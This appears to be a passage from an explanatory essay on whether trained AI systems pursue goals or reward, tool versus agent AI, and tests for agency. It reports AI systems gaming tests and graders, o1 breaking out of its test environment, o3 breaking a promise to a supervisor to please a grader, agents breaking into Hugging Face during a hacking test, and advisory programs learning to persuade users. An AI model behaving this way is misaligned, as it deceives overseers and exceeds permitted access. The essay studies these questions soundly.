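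*Two notions of a goal*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, separates the target states a system steers toward from the success metric that adjusts its behavior. The adjustment stops when training ends but the steering continues, while systems that keep learning, as people do, do both at once. Reward is a success metric, so the dispute is about when it also becomes a target.

The strongest argument that AIs pursue goals doesn't assume that they pursue reward. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs become more driven and more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. Fixed habits are enough for easy tasks. Hard tasks present obstacles that never came up in training, and a system that reliably overcomes them has to try another route when one fails. If it does that across many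 kinds of tasks, it is pursuing results, whatever reward its developers used to train it. The option count then applies to the goal it has learned, even if nobody intended that goal.

I find this a serious reply to Turner's argument, but it needs evidence about how far the persistence extends. The website mentions an OpenAI model, o1, that broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and another that thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA. Both were working on tasks people had given them, and a system can persist in finishing a task without trying to gain resources for later ones.

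Experiments on "reward hacking" are the most direct evidence, but the term covers two behaviors. Turner distinguishes finding an unintended solution, such as writing the expected answers to a program's tests into the code, from trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake. Language models often found unintended solutions in 2025, but he argues that this doesn't establish that they were seeking reward for its own sake, because faking a solution is still a way of appearing to do the task. He has conceded that he was wrong in 2022 to assume that a system would know nothing about reward early in its training. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen reasoning about it. He still predicts that ordinary training alone won't turn a model into a reward optimizer.

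Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish whether a model acts on what its grader rewards or on what other people want. They trained copies of a model on synthetic documents about what the grader rewards, with opposite descriptions for different copies. They then put the model in situations where what the grader supposedly rewarded conflicted with what users or developers wanted. In one, the model had to either break a promise to a supervisor or leave its task unfinished. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks, and 9 percent when they described one that rewards honesty. The model often stated the choice explicitly in its written reasoning.

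A model that cared only about finishing tasks would have broken the promise in both cases, and one that cared only about honesty would have kept it in both. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with the view that reward is never one of a trained model's goals, and Højmark and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking during training. But the result doesn't meet Turner's conditions for counting his prediction as wrong, because they require a system that tries to influence the reward signal itself, and this model only changed its behavior to suit the grader. The documents may have taught the model what people expected of it as well as what would earn reward.

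A July 2026 incident outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they seemed mainly motivated by learning how the test's scorer worked, not by stealing answers. This suggests they cared about the score, but some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which an agent maximizing only its own reward would have no obvious reason to do. METR's investigation did not cover how training had produced this behavior.

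### A test for agency

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test for agency that doesn't require guessing what a system wants. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would change its policy when the effects of its actions changed. A person who throws stones to break a window would stop if stones no longer broke glass, whereas a stone, once thrown, would follow the same path either way.

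Howard's table for Sears fails the test. If mailing a catalog no longer made lapsed customers more likely to return, every catalog mailed to them would lose money, but the table would still list mailing as the action to take.

The analyst and his solver together pass the test as long as he keeps collecting new records. If the world changed, his estimates of the transition probabilities would change too, and the solver would produce a different policy. The solver by itself responds only to the numbers it receives. If the analyst mistyped a probability, its policy could change although the world had stayed the same, and if nobody updated the figures, it would keep producing the old policy even after the world had changed.

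A learning program in operation can also pass, though not for every change, and its agency by this test depends on how much it explores. If catalogs stop working while it is mailing them to lapsed customers, its estimate of the value of mailing will fall. But if that estimate is already so low that it has stopped mailing, even as an experiment, it will get no data showing that catalogs work again.

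The verdict on the table also depends on when the change happens. If catalogs had never brought anyone back, Howard's records would have shown it, and the table would have been different from the start. One could therefore say that the table reflects the agency of the people who made it, much as a frozen neural network reflects its training.

Some of this ambiguity affects the formal version of the test. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) builds on Kenton and colleagues' work but objects that their algorithm needs a causal model with special "mechanism" variables and that they don't define what counts as one. An analyst can model the same situation with or without these variables, and in an example about a mouse, the algorithm finds an agent in one version and none in the other. The algorithm also assumes that some variables represent the agents' utilities, and nobody can readily run it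 on a real system.

A clear answer about whether a system is an agent would still leave the warehouse question open. A program that learns to order stock may be an agent by this definition even if the most drastic thing it can do is hold a bay. The analyst and his solver also meet the definition, though they mail no catalogs themselves and Sears decides whether to use their table.

### Keeping the optimizer an adviser

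Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2012 that advanced AI could work in much the same way. His proposal appeared in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a research group that warned about superintelligent agents. According to the definitions quoted in *Tools versus agents*, a tool AI calculates which action would maximize some quantity, given its data, and then summarizes the calculation for a user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and the other actions that score well. An agent AI makes the same calculation and carries out the action.

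The table that shows a shop's manager what each departure from the policy would cost is a small tool AI in this sense. The protection comes from the user's chance to refuse what the tool suggests, such as killing everyone to prevent human suffering.

Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, where he called such a system a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle". The name emphasizes that the tool, like the agent, searches for the best plan. Refusing a plan protects people only if they can recognize a bad one. The manager can check a table with three lines but not one with 50,000, and a plan that scores well for a reason she hasn't thought of may look good to her.

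*Tools want to become agents* adds that the tool itself is among the resources its owner could use. A capable planner asked for the best way to run the warehouse may well recommend that the owner let it place the orders. It could recommend this without seeking control, simply because the recommendation is correct. The operators of Google's data centers first took a program's advice on cooling, then let it control the equipment because carrying out the advice took too much effort.

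The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that only advise will be less efficient and less economically valuable than ones that act. He argues that they will also be less intelligent, because an agent can learn from its own actions, which Howard's solver could not do.

The disadvantage of an adviser depends on the job. A shop that orders once a week loses almost nothing by having a person approve the order, while a bank of elevators couldn't wait for approval at every floor. Gwern's claim about intelligence is more doubtful. Language models gained much of their ability by learning to predict a fixed body of text, before any reinforcement learning. Developers have still trained them to act because, according to Yudkowsky and Soares's website, customers want it.

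In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues revived the idea of an AI that advises. Their "Scientist AI" would explain what it observes and answer questions, with probabilities attached, instead of acting to please or imitate people. Karnofsky's tool picks the action that scores highest, but the Scientist AI would, in Howard's terms, supply the transition probabilities and leave the rewards and the choice of action to someone else.

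If developers reward an advisory program whenever the manager accepts its recommendation, the recommendation becomes the program's action and the manager becomes part of its environment. The program may then learn to persuade her. A program trained only to get the probabilities right has no incentive to do this, provided its forecasts don't influence the events they predict.

Turner disputes part of the motivation, Bengio's claim that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers by definition. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because training can search for a policy with high reward without producing a policy that seeks reward. Højmark and colleagues' results give Bengio's worry some support, but as a finding about particular training rather than a matter of definition. Yudkowsky and Soares's objection to tools in general also applies to Bengio's design. Engineers can't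 make a system docile just by wanting it to be, and training a program to answer very hard scientific questions might also make it more driven.

The design also can't stop other people from adding what it leaves out. Policy iteration needs only probabilities and rewards, so anyone with access to a good enough Scientist AI could add a list of rewards and a solver, then connect the output to the supplier.

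Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates whether another system's proposed action would cause harm and blocks it if the probability is too high. The limit would have to depend on how quickly the agent acts. If the limit were a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm per action, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day could stay below it every time and still have almost a 10 percent chance of causing serious harm each day.
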